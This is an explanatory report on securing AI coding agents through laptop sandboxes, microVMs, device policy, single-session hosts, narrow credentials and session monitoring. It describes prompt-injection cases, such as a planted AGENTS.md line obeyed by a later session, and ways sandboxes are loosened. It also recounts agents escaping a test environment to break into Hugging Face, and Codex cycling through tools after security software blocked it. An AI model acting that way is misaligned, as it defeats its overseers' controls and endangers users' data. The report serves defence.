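Network access was harder to restrict. OpenAI's first version changed settings so that common tools would send their traffic to a dead address. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory", since a program could ignore the settings and open its own connection. The Windows firewall could block such connections, but it couldn't single out the agent's commands while they ran under the developer's own account. So the current version creates two extra Windows accounts and runs the commands under one of them. The firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from the account meant for offline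 work. An administrator has to approve the setup.

By default, these separate accounts couldn't read the developer's personal folder, because Windows blocks one user from reading another's. OpenAI wanted the sandbox to read whatever the developer could, so the setup program grants the new accounts access to that folder. The Windows sandbox therefore protects well against unwanted changes and connections but, by design, only weakly against unwanted reading. Users can mark particular files, such as stored secrets, as unreadable.

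Claude Code's sandbox works the same way. Once a user turns it on, commands can write only in the working folder but can read the whole computer, except for certain blocked folders. Anthropic's documentation includes a short configuration that makes the home folder unreadable apart from the current project. With that configuration, an agent's shell commands can't open the SSH keys or the tax return.

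The network filter checks the name of the site a program asks for, without looking inside the encrypted connection. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad address such as github.com can let stolen data out, because anyone can have an account there. A program may also be able to name an approved site while connecting to a different one. A company can install a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic, but this takes more work and lets the proxy's operator see everything that passes through.

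Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, so a team that blocks a folder should check that both sets of rules cover it. Connectors need to be sandboxed separately. Anthropic publishes its sandbox as a standalone program that can wrap an MCP server, and *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) includes an example of doing the same with OpenAI's sandbox.

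Many agents have much less than this. Barbaste and colleagues found a wide range of safety controls in the source code of the eleven systems they studied. At the low end, Mini-SWE-Agent limits only cost and the number of steps, which prevents a runaway bill but doesn't protect any files. At the high end, Codex combines written rules, a model that reviews approval requests and the sandbox for three operating systems. Claude Code and Gemini CLI, also among the eleven, have native sandboxes too, according to *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026). A company therefore can't assume that its developers' coding agents are sandboxed.

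### Small virtual machines on the laptop

Seatbelt and bubblewrap restrict programs, but those programs still share the laptop's *kernel*, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw could let one escape its restrictions. A *microVM*, a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly, gives the agent a separate kernel. To reach the laptop, an attacker would also have to break the software that runs the virtual machine. Amazon uses microVMs to keep different customers' code separate in its cloud. Prasakis considers them stronger than containers but leaves open how they compare with Seatbelt.

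SideKernel is a microVM sandbox for Macs that Prasakis built at the Georgia Institute of Technology. It treats the agent as the enemy, whether the cause is prompt injection or a plain mistake. A session goes like this:

1. The developer types `sclaude` in the project folder. SideKernel starts a fresh microVM running Linux and shares that one folder with it.
2. Claude Code runs inside the microVM, where the Mac's other files don't exist.
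3. When Claude Code contacts the model, a small proxy on the Mac adds the login credential to the request. The credential stays out of the microVM, except briefly if the developer first logs in there.
4. If the agent needs a file from elsewhere on the Mac, it can request it, and the developer approves or refuses in a window outside the sandbox.
5. The developer can cut off all network traffic except the connection to Anthropic's model. Restoring it takes the developer's approval.

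Unlike Codex, this setup keeps files out of the agent's reach unless someone shares them, so SSH keys are absent by default. That is also the main attraction of a fresh remote machine. For convenience, Prasakis accepts the risk that the agent can destroy anything in the shared folder, and that a malicious agent can open a network service that automatically appears on the Mac.

Prasakis, who developed SideKernel, compared it with four rivals by running 23 tests of whether each product had a built-in way to do things that users had found awkward, such as sharing files. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. The tests covered only features. Prasakis didn't measure how much SideKernel slows a session down, and nobody has formally reviewed its security. Agents running in SideKernel also can't test native Mac apps, because its microVM runs Linux.

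Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, released three prototypes in which a coding agent (Claude Code, Codex or Pi) sends every command to a separate Linux sandbox. The sandbox can access only the folders and internet hosts that the user has allowed. One prototype uses Apple's container software, another uses a full machine emulator, and the third uses WebAssembly, a format for running code in isolation.

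Most people don't seem to use tools like these. In an informal survey by Prasakis, 26 of 68 users of coding agents (38%) said they currently ran their agent in an isolated environment. Seven had stopped doing so, and 35 had never tried it, including 21 who had never considered it. About a third of the 68 worked in cybersecurity, and Prasakis expects the rate among ordinary users to be lower.

The survey may also miss some people who were protected. Seven of those who had "never" used an isolated environment said their agent's built-in sandbox was enough, and 26 of the 68 used Codex, which has a sandbox on by default. The 38% is better read as the share who knew they had set up isolation.

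People who had tried isolation complained mostly about inconvenience. Of the 33 current and former users, eight disliked rebuilding their setup from scratch, eight had trouble with network connections, and only four said the sandbox was slow. Remote sessions also need a prepared environment, but one engineer can prepare it for everyone.

A microVM can also fail to contain an agent. Prasakis points to OpenAI's agents, which in July 2026 exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to get out of a test environment and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They escaped on OpenAI's own infrastructure, so the incident doesn't show that remote machines are inherently safer. But an agent that escapes on a laptop can reach the employee's files and logins, while one that escapes on a machine the company created for a single session may find very little, provided that the surrounding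 network is closed to it.

### Central device policy

Sandbox settings on individual laptops are of limited use to a company that can't enforce them. Many companies already use Microsoft Intune to apply security settings to employees' devices. In November 2026 Microsoft presented several new controls for local agents, and *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (Microsoft, 2026) explains how to use them.

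The bluntest control blocks laptops with forbidden software from company resources. An administrator lists a forbidden application, such as an AI agent, and Microsoft Intune marks any device that has it as non-compliant. Conditional Access, another Microsoft service, can then block the device until the employee removes the application. The block applies even while the agent is idle.

During the public preview, administrators can't add npm packages, editor extensions or standalone executables to the list. Developers often install coding agents in these forms, so the policy may apply to a vendor's desktop app but not to its command-line agent.

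A second control limits agents that the company allows. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) let an agent's developer run each task inside a boundary that Windows enforces. In Intune, the administrator sets the most access an agent can have, making each folder off limits, read-only or writable and allowing or blocking network access. If an agent requests a container that exceeds these limits, Windows rejects the request and returns enough information for the agent to adjust. A company could use this to allow access to the project folder and block the folder that holds credentials, without relying on each developer to get the settings right.

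This is close to what a security team would want, but it is very new. According to *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (Nair, 2026), Windows 11 already includes MXC, but the Intune policy that controls it is in private preview. The policy applies only to agents built to use MXC, starting with GitHub Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, so it doesn't restrict an agent that never requests a container.

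Microsoft's security product Defender can monitor or block local agents as they run, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI (Burgerhout, 2026, *Microsoft Ignite 2026*). This feature is generally available on Windows to customers with the right licence. Burgerhout, who writes about Intune for administrators, found that almost everything else in Microsoft's announcement was in preview and advised against building a rollout plan on the private previews.

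Microsoft also offers Intune settings against OpenClaw, an open-source agent that employees may install without asking. The settings include firewall rules that block outbound connections from programs such as Node.js, which runs OpenClaw as well as much legitimate software. HTMD Blog's *New Local AI Agent Security Baseline in MS Intune* reports Microsoft's warning that the settings may miss some ways of running an agent and may disrupt other applications. The disruption may be tolerable for an office worker but could keep a web developer from working.

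### What local controls leave open

*Agentics*, whose author sells a hosted alternative, overstates the risk when it calls local coding agents "inherently unsafe". A company could issue only Macs, support only Claude Code, require the sandbox, make home folders unreadable and approve a short list of internet hosts. An instruction planted in a test file could still lead the agent to damage the project or misuse a connector, but a shell command it triggered couldn't read the SSH keys or send them to an unapproved server. These controls would remove much of the danger *Agentics* describes without any remote machines.

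Most companies have a varied collection of laptops. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs extra packages. If they are missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. According to Anthropic's May 2026 documentation, native Windows support was planned but not yet available. Docker, which many developers use to run databases and other services for testing, doesn't work inside the sandbox, so teams often have to exempt it. A security team has to get all this right on every laptop, and again whenever someone adopts another agent. With remote sessions, it can fix a mistake once, in the image that every machine starts from.

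Users can also undo the protection. Codex has a menu option for full access, and Claude Code can retry a failed command outside its sandbox if the user approves, which a user tired of approval prompts may do without checking the command. Administrators can make Claude Code refuse to run when the sandbox isn't available, and can remove the option to retry outside it. But if the company and the user both list folders where commands may write, Claude Code combines the two lists, so a developer can widen the company's limits. A developer who controls the laptop can also install a different agent that has no sandbox.

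Even with perfect settings, the agent runs on a machine that its owner uses for everything else. A sandbox restricts the agent's access to the rest of the laptop, but it doesn't protect the agent from other software there. Malware from a browser extension or a poisoned package runs outside the sandbox, so it can read the transcripts that Claude Code stores in the home folder, or start an agent itself with the checks off, as the Nx script did.

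A company that can run agents in a centrally controlled microVM on every laptop has a good alternative to remote sessions. In Prasakis's comparison, Docker Sandboxes comes closest to this setup, with lists of allowed sites, a store for secrets and central rules. Moving sessions off these laptops would add little protection for the files on their disks. The company would gain by separating the agent's work from the employee's browsing, downloads and other software, and by having fewer machines to maintain.

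## Isolation and credentials on company-run hosts

When an agent session moves from an employee's laptop to a company server, it loses access to personal files such as a tax return in the Documents folder, because those files aren't on the server. The company gets this benefit automatically, but other security benefits depend on how it builds the server.

*Isolation* limits what one compromised session can reach, including files, running programs, credentials, networks and other people's sessions. If a company put twenty developers' sessions on one long-running machine with an administrator's key on its disk, that machine would be more dangerous than any of the developers' laptops.

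In its guide to running Claude Code on company machines, Anthropic warns that the runner "executes arbitrary, model-directed code on your infrastructure" for anyone who can start a session. The guide lists protections to put in place before connecting the machines to production systems. Most of them either separate sessions from one another or reduce what a session could steal.

### A fresh machine for each session

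Suppose the tests for auth.ts load a malicious package that starts a program in the background. If the company keeps the machine running for the next session, the program is still there when a colleague's code and credentials arrive.

The company can prevent this by giving each session a new virtual machine or container and destroying it afterwards. A *container* is a group of programs that the operating system keeps apart from everything else on the same computer, with its own files and network settings. When Claude Code's runner ends a session, it sends no stop signal to a program that has detached itself from the command that launched it, so only destroying the container or virtual machine reliably stops that program.

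Reusing a disk can also let later sessions read files from earlier ones. By default, the runner leaves behind each session's transcript, uploaded files and anything else Claude wrote in the session's folder, and all sessions run under the same user account. Anthropic offers a setting that deletes these folders, but it doesn't work if something kills the runner first, and it doesn't cover files saved elsewhere, such as in the temporary folder.

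Anthropic's sample configurations fall short of its own advice. They run up to four sessions in one container, and the sample for Docker Compose, a tool for starting containers, restarts the same container with its old disk. Anthropic says to use the Docker Compose sample only for evaluation and to change the others before production, but an engineer who copies a sample and sees it work could easily leave a company running the weaker setup.

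### One owner per host

Claude Code's rule of one owner per runner matters because colleagues have different access rights. If a contractor and a payroll engineer shared a host, an attacker who took over the contractor's session could reach payroll code that the contractor's account can't open. The next runner on a host can serve someone else, so the rule protects the payroll engineer only if that runner starts on a clean disk.

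Several sessions from one person can share a container with less danger, since that person already has access to all the work. Sharing still gives an attacker more access than necessary, because someone who takes over a session that updates the public website could read the credentials of one that repairs the payment system.

The rule also doesn't always keep different people's work separate. With Claude Tag, employees start sessions by writing to Claude in a Slack channel. These sessions have no user account attached, so Anthropic treats the Claude Tag agent as their owner. A runner that accepts several of them can mix work that different people requested. Limiting each runner to one session prevents this.

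### Why a shared kernel is a weaker boundary

Containers on the same computer share its kernel, as sandboxed programs on a laptop do, so a kernel flaw could let a program in one container reach the others. Each virtual machine has its own kernel.

Cognition's *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents* (2026) argues that containers are unsuitable for agents, which write their own code and run commands that nobody has reviewed. Cognition makes the coding agent Devin and sells the alternative to containers. It overstates the risk when it says that one compromised session can access every other container, because the attacker first needs a working escape. But the basic argument is right, and escapes are hard to dismiss as theoretical after OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026.

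If fifty developers' containers share one server, a container escape exposes all fifty developers' sessions. Running each developer's containers in a separate virtual machine limits the exposure to that developer's sessions. A company that can't afford a virtual machine per session could reasonably give each developer one and use containers to separate the sessions inside it.

Cognition spent more than a year building its own microVM system. Few companies need to do that, because they can rent virtual machines. 12 Grams of Carbon describes a setup in which a developer gets microVMs from a hosting provider and a script copies the code onto each new one. If the agent wrecks a machine, the developer replaces it. Cloudflare, a network and cloud computing provider, offers a similar arrangement for Claude agents. Each session gets its own sandbox and its own rules for outgoing traffic.

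A virtual machine doesn't limit what a session can do with a key it legitimately holds, so an attacker who controls a session with a key to the production database can use that key without escaping the virtual machine.

### How a session gets its credentials

The safest starting point is a machine image with no long-lived keys. The *image* is the prepared disk from which each new machine starts, so every session can read a key stored there, no matter who started the session. The image for the auth.ts job should contain the test tools and no credentials for other systems.

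The session still needs a copy of the code. Claude Code's runner copies it before launching the company's setup script, so the company needs a way to supply a credential before that script runs. The company can replace the runner's copying step with a script that requests a short-lived credential for one repository. For code on github.com, it can instead use Anthropic's optional proxy, which supplies the GitHub login from Anthropic's side. This keeps the login off the host, but the company has to trust Anthropic with it.

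The rest of the session's access can come from the identity of the person who started it. Anthropic documents the parts of the process, which could run like this for auth.ts:

1. Anthropic's control plane issues a session token. This is a signed statement that names the company's environment, the session and the user who created it.
2. Before Claude starts, the company's setup script sends the token to a credential service that the company runs.
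3. The service checks the signature against keys that Anthropic publishes. It also checks that the token names the right environment, is meant for a session and hasn't expired.
4. The service issues a session credential. This one lets the session push changes to the repository that holds auth.ts and use a test database for an hour.
5. The script passes the credential to Claude Code and starts it.

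Skipping part of step 3 is an easy mistake. Anthropic signs tokens for all its customers' self-hosted environments with the same set of keys, so a service that checked only the signature would accept a token from another company's session. Anthropic's checking tool for setup scripts verifies the signature and expiry date, but the script must do the other checks.

Step 4 determines how much damage a compromised session can do. If the developer who started the session also administers the production database, the service shouldn't give the session that access. Any program in the session, including the malicious package, can read the token and present it, and the service can't identify which program sent it. So the company has to assume that an attacker in the session can get any credential the service would issue for that session.

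The session token lasts four hours by default and eight at most. Anthropic publishes no list of cancelled tokens, so a service that checks tokens in this way will accept a stolen one until it expires. If the auth.ts session runs from 9:00 to 9:20 a.m., a thief could use its token until nearly 1:00 p.m. Capy, another agent product, issues tokens that last 30 minutes, and services are supposed to check each one with Capy's server. A stolen token can then be cut off much sooner, but the company's internal access depends on that server being up.

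A short token lifetime does little against an attacker who is ready to act. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). They had taken a publishing token from the memory of a program that runs TanStack's automated builds, according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321*. Even Capy's 30-minute lifetime would have given them enough time. A token without permission to publish packages would have stopped that step, and an agent repairing tests doesn't need to publish anything.

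### Keeping keys off the agent's machine

A stronger defence is to keep the real key away from the agent's code. In 12 Grams of Carbon's design, the agent's machine holds only placeholders. When the agent sends a request to an outside service, a proxy on another machine checks whether the request is allowed and, if so, replaces the placeholder with the real key. A malicious package could still send requests through the proxy during the session, but it couldn't copy the key and use it later. If the key can delete repositories, the proxy also needs a rule that blocks deletions.

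According to Anthropic, Claude Managed Agents is designed to run the agent's code in a sandbox and keep the harness, session history and stored secrets outside it. A company that hosts the sandbox can undo some of this separation by leaving other keys on the same machine. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* tells developers to keep their Claude API key off that machine because the agent's commands could read it.

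Claude Code can't separate everything in this way. The harness runs on the same machine and under the same user account as the commands, so those commands can read the credential it uses to call the model. If the company sends model requests through its own Amazon or Google account, an attacker in the session could run up charges there. Anthropic says a company can't keep this credential out of the session, and advises giving the identity behind it permission only to call the chosen models.

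### The host's own identity

Cloud machines usually have their own identity, which lets them download an image or write to a log, for example, without a stored password. A program on the machine gets temporary keys for this identity from the *metadata service*, which cloud providers offer at a fixed address, 169.254.169.254. If a session can reach that address, it can take on the host's identity. If the host has broad rights in the cloud account, the session then has them too, even if its own credentials are tightly limited.

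Network rules for the surrounding subnet don't catch these requests, so Anthropic says to block the address in the container itself. On Amazon's cloud, an administrator can also require the newer version of the service and limit its replies to one network hop, so that they normally reach the host but not a container running on it. The company's setup script runs in the same container, so it also loses access to the host's identity and has to use the session token or another login with limited access.

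These blocks can fail, or an engineer can forget one when building a new image, so the host's identity should have very few permissions.

### Who can start a session

These machines can reach internal databases and services, so permission to start a session on one is valuable. Claude Code gives companies little control over who has that permission.

According to Anthropic's documentation, its self-hosted environments have no per-environment access control, so any member of the company's Anthropic organisation can start a session in any of them. A company might create an environment called "payments" for six engineers, but a colleague in marketing with a Claude account could select it too. If the company connects Slack channels to the environment, by default anyone in the Slack workspace can start sessions there, even without a Claude account. An administrator can reserve a host for one person's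 sessions, but this doesn't restrict who can send work to the environment.

The company can add some control by configuring its credential service to issue payments credentials only to the payments team, and its copying script to fetch payments code only for that team. The marketing colleague would then get neither, but might still be able to run commands on a machine inside the network if the scripts let the session start. Anthropic advises storing on these hosts only data and credentials that everyone who can start a session may read.

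A thief with a stolen web login gets the same permission. Developers can start sessions from a browser or phone, so the thief doesn't need a company laptop or a connection to the company's private network. The firewall doesn't block the thief's job, because the runner collects it over its own outgoing connection. The session token correctly names the developer's account, so the credential service issues the developer's usual session credentials. The thief can then read the results in the browser, even if the machine can contact only Anthropic's addresses.

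When developers run agents only on their laptops, a stolen Claude login doesn't normally let the thief run commands on a machine, unless the developer has turned on Remote Control. Self-hosting makes the login more valuable to a thief, so the company should require a strong second factor for it, as it would for remote access to a server.

People who can change a repository can also influence sessions that other people start. A repository may contain Claude Code settings, and someone could commit one that turns off the sandbox. The runner checks for such settings, but by default it only logs a warning and starts the session. To block the session, an administrator has to choose the stricter mode.

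Another risk comes from an option that saves an agent's unfinished commits to a branch, a separate line of changes in the repository. When the session resumes, the runner fetches that branch without checking who last changed it, so anyone allowed to push to the branch could plant code in a colleague's session. Anthropic tells companies to restrict who can push to it before they turn the option on.

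### Risks that spread across the fleet

An attacker usually has to compromise employee laptops one at a time, but company-run hosts have components in common, and an attacker who controls a shared component can reach many sessions.

Runners use a secret to register with Anthropic. Anyone who has it can register a runner and collect any session waiting in that runner's environment. If the company keeps a fixed set of runners, the secret is on every host, where any session's code can read it. One compromised session could then expose many others, however well the virtual machines separate them.

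Anthropic's remedy is to create runners on demand. A separate program, the orchestrator, holds the secret on a machine that never runs users' code. When a session is waiting, the orchestrator has the company's cloud start a new machine and gives that machine a *work order*. The work order can register one runner and then expires, so an attacker who took over the session would find at most a used work order.

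If the registration secret leaks from a fixed fleet, the company has to create a new one, distribute it to the runners and revoke the old one. According to Anthropic, runners that still have the old secret fail the next time they contact Anthropic, then shut down. The company has to notice the leak itself, though. Managed Agents uses a similar key for self-hosted sandboxes, and Anthropic's *Security model* says Anthropic may spot unusual use but can't know that someone has stolen the key. It suggests giving each group of users that the company wants to keep apart its own workspace and environment, so that a stolen key exposes fewer sessions.

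The image is an even better target, because malicious code added to it runs in every new session and can give the attacker that session's credentials. Starting from a fresh machine doesn't help, since each one is created from the same infected image. Anthropic doesn't inspect customers' images, so the company has to control who can change them and which software goes into them.

A shared *cache*, which stores downloaded packages or build results to speed up later jobs, can spread an infection in the same way. If one session can write to a cache that others read, its code can reach them even when the virtual machines have no flaws. The TanStack attackers used a poisoned build cache. In December 2025 a researcher had found a similar route into Angular, Google's framework for web applications. *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* (adnanthekhan) reports that an attacker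 could have gone from an unimportant repository to the main one, and that Google has since fixed the problem.

The safest approach is to have a trusted job fill the cache and give sessions read-only access to it. For large repositories, Anthropic suggests including a copy in the image or keeping one on a disk used by only one person.

### The precedent of build runners

Software teams have for years used a very similar arrangement called a *build runner*, a program that automatically tests and packages code whenever someone changes it. GitHub Actions, for example, can run these jobs on GitHub's machines or the customer's own. Like an agent host, a build runner executes code that many people can influence and often holds credentials for important systems.

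GitHub made this mistake between February and July 2023, when it had its own reusable runners attached to a public repository, according to *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* (adnanthekhan, 2023). The repository held the code for the images that GitHub's hosted runners start from. The researcher got onto the reusable runners and stayed on one for five days. This gave access to administrator credentials for an internal cloud of Mac computers and to a token that could change the image code.

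An attacker in that position might have infected the machines that build software for a large share of GitHub's customers. Adnanthekhan, who was working within GitHub's bug bounty programme, did not try this and can't say whether another check would have caught it. GitHub rated the problem critical and paid $20,000. Its documentation had already warned customers about running outsiders' code on machines that persist between jobs.

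The same weakness would have let the security researcher John Stawinski publish malicious versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, according to DevClass' *Spotlight on GitHub self-hosted runners again as researcher demonstrates attack on PyTorch*. SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain* notes that a runner set up with GitHub's default steps stays in place between jobs. OODA Loop reports that researchers found thousands of other repositories open to the same attack. The recommended fix was to use isolated, single-use runners and require approval of outsiders' code before it runs.

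Single-use machines don't prevent all credential theft, as a criminal campaign in November 2026 showed. Zorz (2026) reports in *Check your GitHub repos* that an attacker used 4,837 stolen GitHub accounts to probe 61,764 repositories. The attacker's script ran in more than 1,800 of them and sent out passwords and cloud credentials. It also collected tokens for AI tools, including Anthropic's and Cursor's.

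Zorz doesn't say how many of these jobs ran on GitHub's machines, but most GitHub jobs did in 2023, and GitHub destroys each of its hosted machines after one job. Many of the victims therefore probably had a fresh virtual machine for every job. A fresh machine wouldn't have protected them, because the script ran inside the job that held the secrets, but narrower credentials would have reduced the loss.

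The script also changed permissions in victims' Amazon accounts and added new ways to sign in to their Azure applications, and these changes remained in effect after the owners had replaced every password and token. This is a good reason not to let session credentials change permissions in the cloud account.

A team can work out which permissions a build job needs because the job mostly runs the same scripts each time. This is harder for an agent session because the agent chooses its commands as it goes. An attacker may also be able to influence those choices with a sentence in a bug report. Companies adopting agents can, however, follow existing practice and use single-use machines and narrow credentials from the start, rather than learning after an attack that they need them.

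### Who patches and watches the machines

The company is responsible for patching the image for its Claude Code runners. Automatic updates are off inside sessions, so a security fix reaches a session only after someone updates the software on the host or rebuilds the image. If a serious flaw in Git becomes public, for example, someone has to build a new image, test it and replace the machines already running. The company needs to name that person and a deputy in advance.

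The runners also need monitoring. Their basic health check shows only that the program is running, so it won't detect a runner that has stopped collecting work. The security team needs further alerts for unrecognised runners and unapproved changes to the image.

Per-session machines also cost more. Anthropic suggests starting with 4 GiB of memory and two processors per session, so 300 developers with one open session each would need 1,200 GiB and 600 processors. By default, a finished session keeps its slot in case the user returns, so many of these machines would sit idle. The company can release idle sessions sooner, but a returning user then has to wait for a new copy of the code and may lose unsaved work. Complaints about these delays and losses lead teams to keep machines running and reuse disks.

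Cognition says it took more than nine months to build its software for starting, tracking and removing virtual machines, and that it has a dedicated team for each layer of its system. It also describes a large data company that gave up on a similar project. 12 Grams of Carbon reports a heavy maintenance load too. Coder says 70% of the 100 engineering organisations it assessed were running agents on infrastructure "never designed to support them", but that description is vague.

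All three sell to companies that decide not to build their own systems. Cognition's figures also come from a service that runs thousands of machines at once, which few customers need to do. A company that already operates single-use build runners has much of the equipment and, more importantly, the staff. One that doesn't should work out the salaries it would have to pay before it considers the security benefits.

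### A worked example

The table below gives illustrative counts of what an attacker could reach in three setups at a hypothetical company with 200 developers, 300 repositories and 40 internal systems. In each setup, a developer asks an agent to fix auth.ts, and a malicious package takes over the session.

| Within the attacker's reach | Laptop without a sandbox | Careless shared host | Well-built host for one session |
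|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets the session uses for its task | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Other secrets on the machine | 18 | 5 | 0 |
| Secrets in other people's old transcripts | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| **Total secrets** | **20** | **57** | **4** |
| Repositories | 30 | 300 | 1 |
| Internal systems | 12 | 40 | 2 |

On the laptop, the attacker finds the developer's GitHub and Claude logins, an SSH key, a cloud login, a package registry token and 15 passwords in project files. The developer can open 30 repositories and reach 12 internal systems through the company's private network.

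The carelessly configured host has three powerful credentials in its image, including a GitHub token for the whole company. The attacker can also take the registration secret and the host's identity. The company left Anthropic's Docker sample in place, so the disk still holds transcripts from 25 developers, with an average of two secrets per developer. Nobody restricted the network, so the attacker can reach all 40 internal systems.

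A well-built host holds a session token, a credential for the model, permission to push to one repository, and a login for a test database. On the network, it can reach only that database and the internal package registry.

Moving sessions from laptops to the carelessly built host made the company less secure, because the attacker gets nearly three times as many secrets and ten times as many repositories as on the laptop. With the well-built host, the attacker gets a fifth as many secrets as on the laptop, and those secrets grant narrower access and expire sooner. A simple count doesn't reflect the differences in access and lifetime, since a test password and an administrator's key each count as one secret. A good sandbox would also considerably reduce the laptop's figures.

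The well-built fleet can expose more repositories than the unprotected laptop if an attacker gets into the image instead of one session. If each developer starts three sessions a day, the fleet runs 600 sessions from that image and issues 2,400 credentials daily. If those sessions cover 120 repositories, the attacker could change code in all of them within a day, four times as many as from the laptop. The company should therefore guard the job that builds the image as carefully as its production systems, and let very few people change it.

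## What security teams can see

A malicious package that takes over an agent session can steal that session's secrets even on a well-built host. To limit the damage, the security team has to notice the theft, find the session and work out what happened in it. How well the team can do this depends on the records that the agent's machine and surrounding services keep.

Vendors use "visibility" for anything from a list of installed apps to a full recording. For agent sessions, it is more useful to define it as the ability to answer four questions:

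1. Which sessions exist?
2. What did each one do?
3. On whose behalf did it act?
4. At whose instruction did it take each action: the user's, or that of someone who planted text in material the agent read?

The last two questions can have different answers. If a developer asks an agent to fix auth.ts and a comment planted by an attacker makes it upload a key, the session acts on the developer's behalf throughout, but the attacker instigated the upload. A company that can't tell who instigated it may blame the developer.

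### The records that answer them

| Record | What it contains | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Agents installed on each machine, or sessions listed by the control plane | Which sessions exist |
| Process and file events | Programs that ran, what started them, and files they opened or changed | What the session did |
| Network and name-lookup logs | Addresses the machine contacted and site names it looked up | What the session did |
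| Tool-call logs | Actions the harness carried out, and whether a person approved them | What the session did |
| Model requests | The text the model received, and its replies | What the session did, and at whose instruction |
| Transcript | The stored prompts, replies, actions and results | What the session did, and at whose instruction |
| Identity records | Logins, and the credentials issued to each session | On whose behalf it acted |

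Security teams can use the control plane's list to confirm that agent sessions took place, but it includes only sessions that went through the control plane. An inventory of installed software shows only that sessions were possible.

The transcript is the most complete record, but it misses anything the agent's commands do silently. It records `npm install` and its output, but a script inside one of the packages may start other programs and print nothing. The security firm Sysdig captured ten seconds of a session in which the developer saw a single response while the operating system recorded 64 program launches.

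### How an agent looks to endpoint security software

*Endpoint security software* runs on laptops and servers, records programs, files and connections, and blocks behaviour that resembles an attack. An agent's command can look just like its user's because it runs under the same account, with the same tools and credentials. The main difference is which programs launched it. The software can often record that Claude Code started a shell, which started npm, but this doesn't show whose instruction the agent was following.

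A hijacked agent may go unnoticed. The Hacker News (2026) describes a demonstration in which poisoned inputs tricked a coding agent into running an attacker's code. The attack could evade endpoint security because the agent was working inside the user's trusted session.

Rules written to catch attackers can also fire on ordinary agent work. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) found this in a week of alerts that agents triggered on customers' Windows machines in June 2026. Credential access accounted for 56.2% of the blocking alerts, counted by affected machine, and running suspicious programs for another 28.8%.

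In one case, a browser add-on for Claude Code decrypted the browser's protected data. Sophos considered this almost certainly harmless but still thought it was right to block it. In another, Codex tried to download Python from its official site using certutil, a Windows tool that attackers often misuse. After Sophos blocked that, Codex tried several variations, and ten minutes later it switched to another commonly misused tool. Trying one tool after another used to be good evidence of a human intruder.

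These figures show that endpoint software can recognise an agent's commands on an employee's machine and stop some of them. Because they are shares of alerts, they don't show how often a normal session triggers an alert or how many hijacked sessions trigger none. The security team also has to deal with the false alarms. If it turns off a rule because agents keep triggering it, that rule will no longer warn the team about real attackers.

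Some alerts should be easier to interpret on a company host that runs only coding sessions. Employees don't use browsers on that host, so a program looking for browser passwords would have few innocent explanations. Downloads and failed commands would still be ambiguous, because coding agents routinely produce both.

### Linking an action to an instruction

*AgentSight* (2025), a research paper, describes a gap between an agent's own logs and system monitoring. The logs contain the prompts but miss what happens outside the agent's process. System monitors record which programs and files were involved, but not why the agent used them.

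*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Linux tool meant to close this gap. The tool reads the agent's exchanges with the model on the machine itself, where the text isn't yet encrypted, and gives each exchange a number. Programs that the agent starts and files that it writes inherit the number, as does any unrelated program that later opens one of those files.

AgentLoupe was tested on two staged attacks. In the first, an agent set up an hourly job that opened a connection to an attacker. The operating system's scheduler ran the job after the agent had exited, so the process tree didn't link the job to the agent, but AgentLoupe traced the connection back to the original request. In the second, one session added a malicious line to AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for agents, and a later session obeyed it after an ordinary request from its user. AgentLoupe linked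 the second session to the first through the file, which showed that the user hadn't asked for the malicious command.

AgentLoupe made three ordinary tasks take 4.5% to 8% longer. Two staged attacks are weak evidence, and Bao and colleagues didn't measure how often the tool misses a link or draws a false one. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool that slowed test workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%. That tool follows processes and files but doesn't try to recover the instruction.

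Both tools need Linux, so a company could install them more easily on its servers than on employees' Macs and Windows laptops. Single-use machines would also stop the first attack, because the scheduled job would disappear with the machine. The second could survive if the agent committed AGENTS.md to the repository. AgentLoupe keeps its numbers in one machine's kernel, so they wouldn't be copied to the next host with the file. An investigator would have to use the repository's history to find the session that added the line.

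### Logging agents on laptops

Laptops can produce many of the same records. Claude Code running on a laptop or a server can send events to the company's log system in OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring data. According to Anthropic, the events cover prompts, tool calls, permission decisions and model requests. Each event carries a session ID, and a prompt ID groups the actions that followed each prompt.

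The export is off until a company turns it on. By default, Claude Code then records the length of each prompt but not its text, and leaves out commands and arguments. An investigator might learn that the agent ran a shell command for three seconds, but not which command. Administrators can add these details and can also save every request to the model in full, except for the model's extended reasoning.

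They can also fix where the events are sent. But unless they lock the setting that enables each type of record, a developer or a settings file in a repository can turn that type off.

An investigator can't tell from the prompt ID whose instruction the agent followed. Planted text reaches the model in a tool result, so the command it triggers carries the ID of the user's harmless prompt. To find the real source, the investigator needs the text the model read.

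Several products released in 2026 look for agents across a company's laptops. Tanium, which sells software for managing company computers, launched one called AgentSight on 18 November. It is unrelated to the AgentSight research paper. Sugue (2026) reports in *Tanium launches AgentSight to track AI agents on devices* that the product finds agents, models and MCP servers on Windows, macOS and Linux and links each one to a device and the person who installed it.

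This gives a company a useful inventory, but it isn't clear how much the product records about each session. Tanium says it keeps a tamper-evident record of what each agent did, but its technology chief used the future tense when describing a log that lists the actions in order and includes the prompt that started them. A buyer should ask to see that log working.

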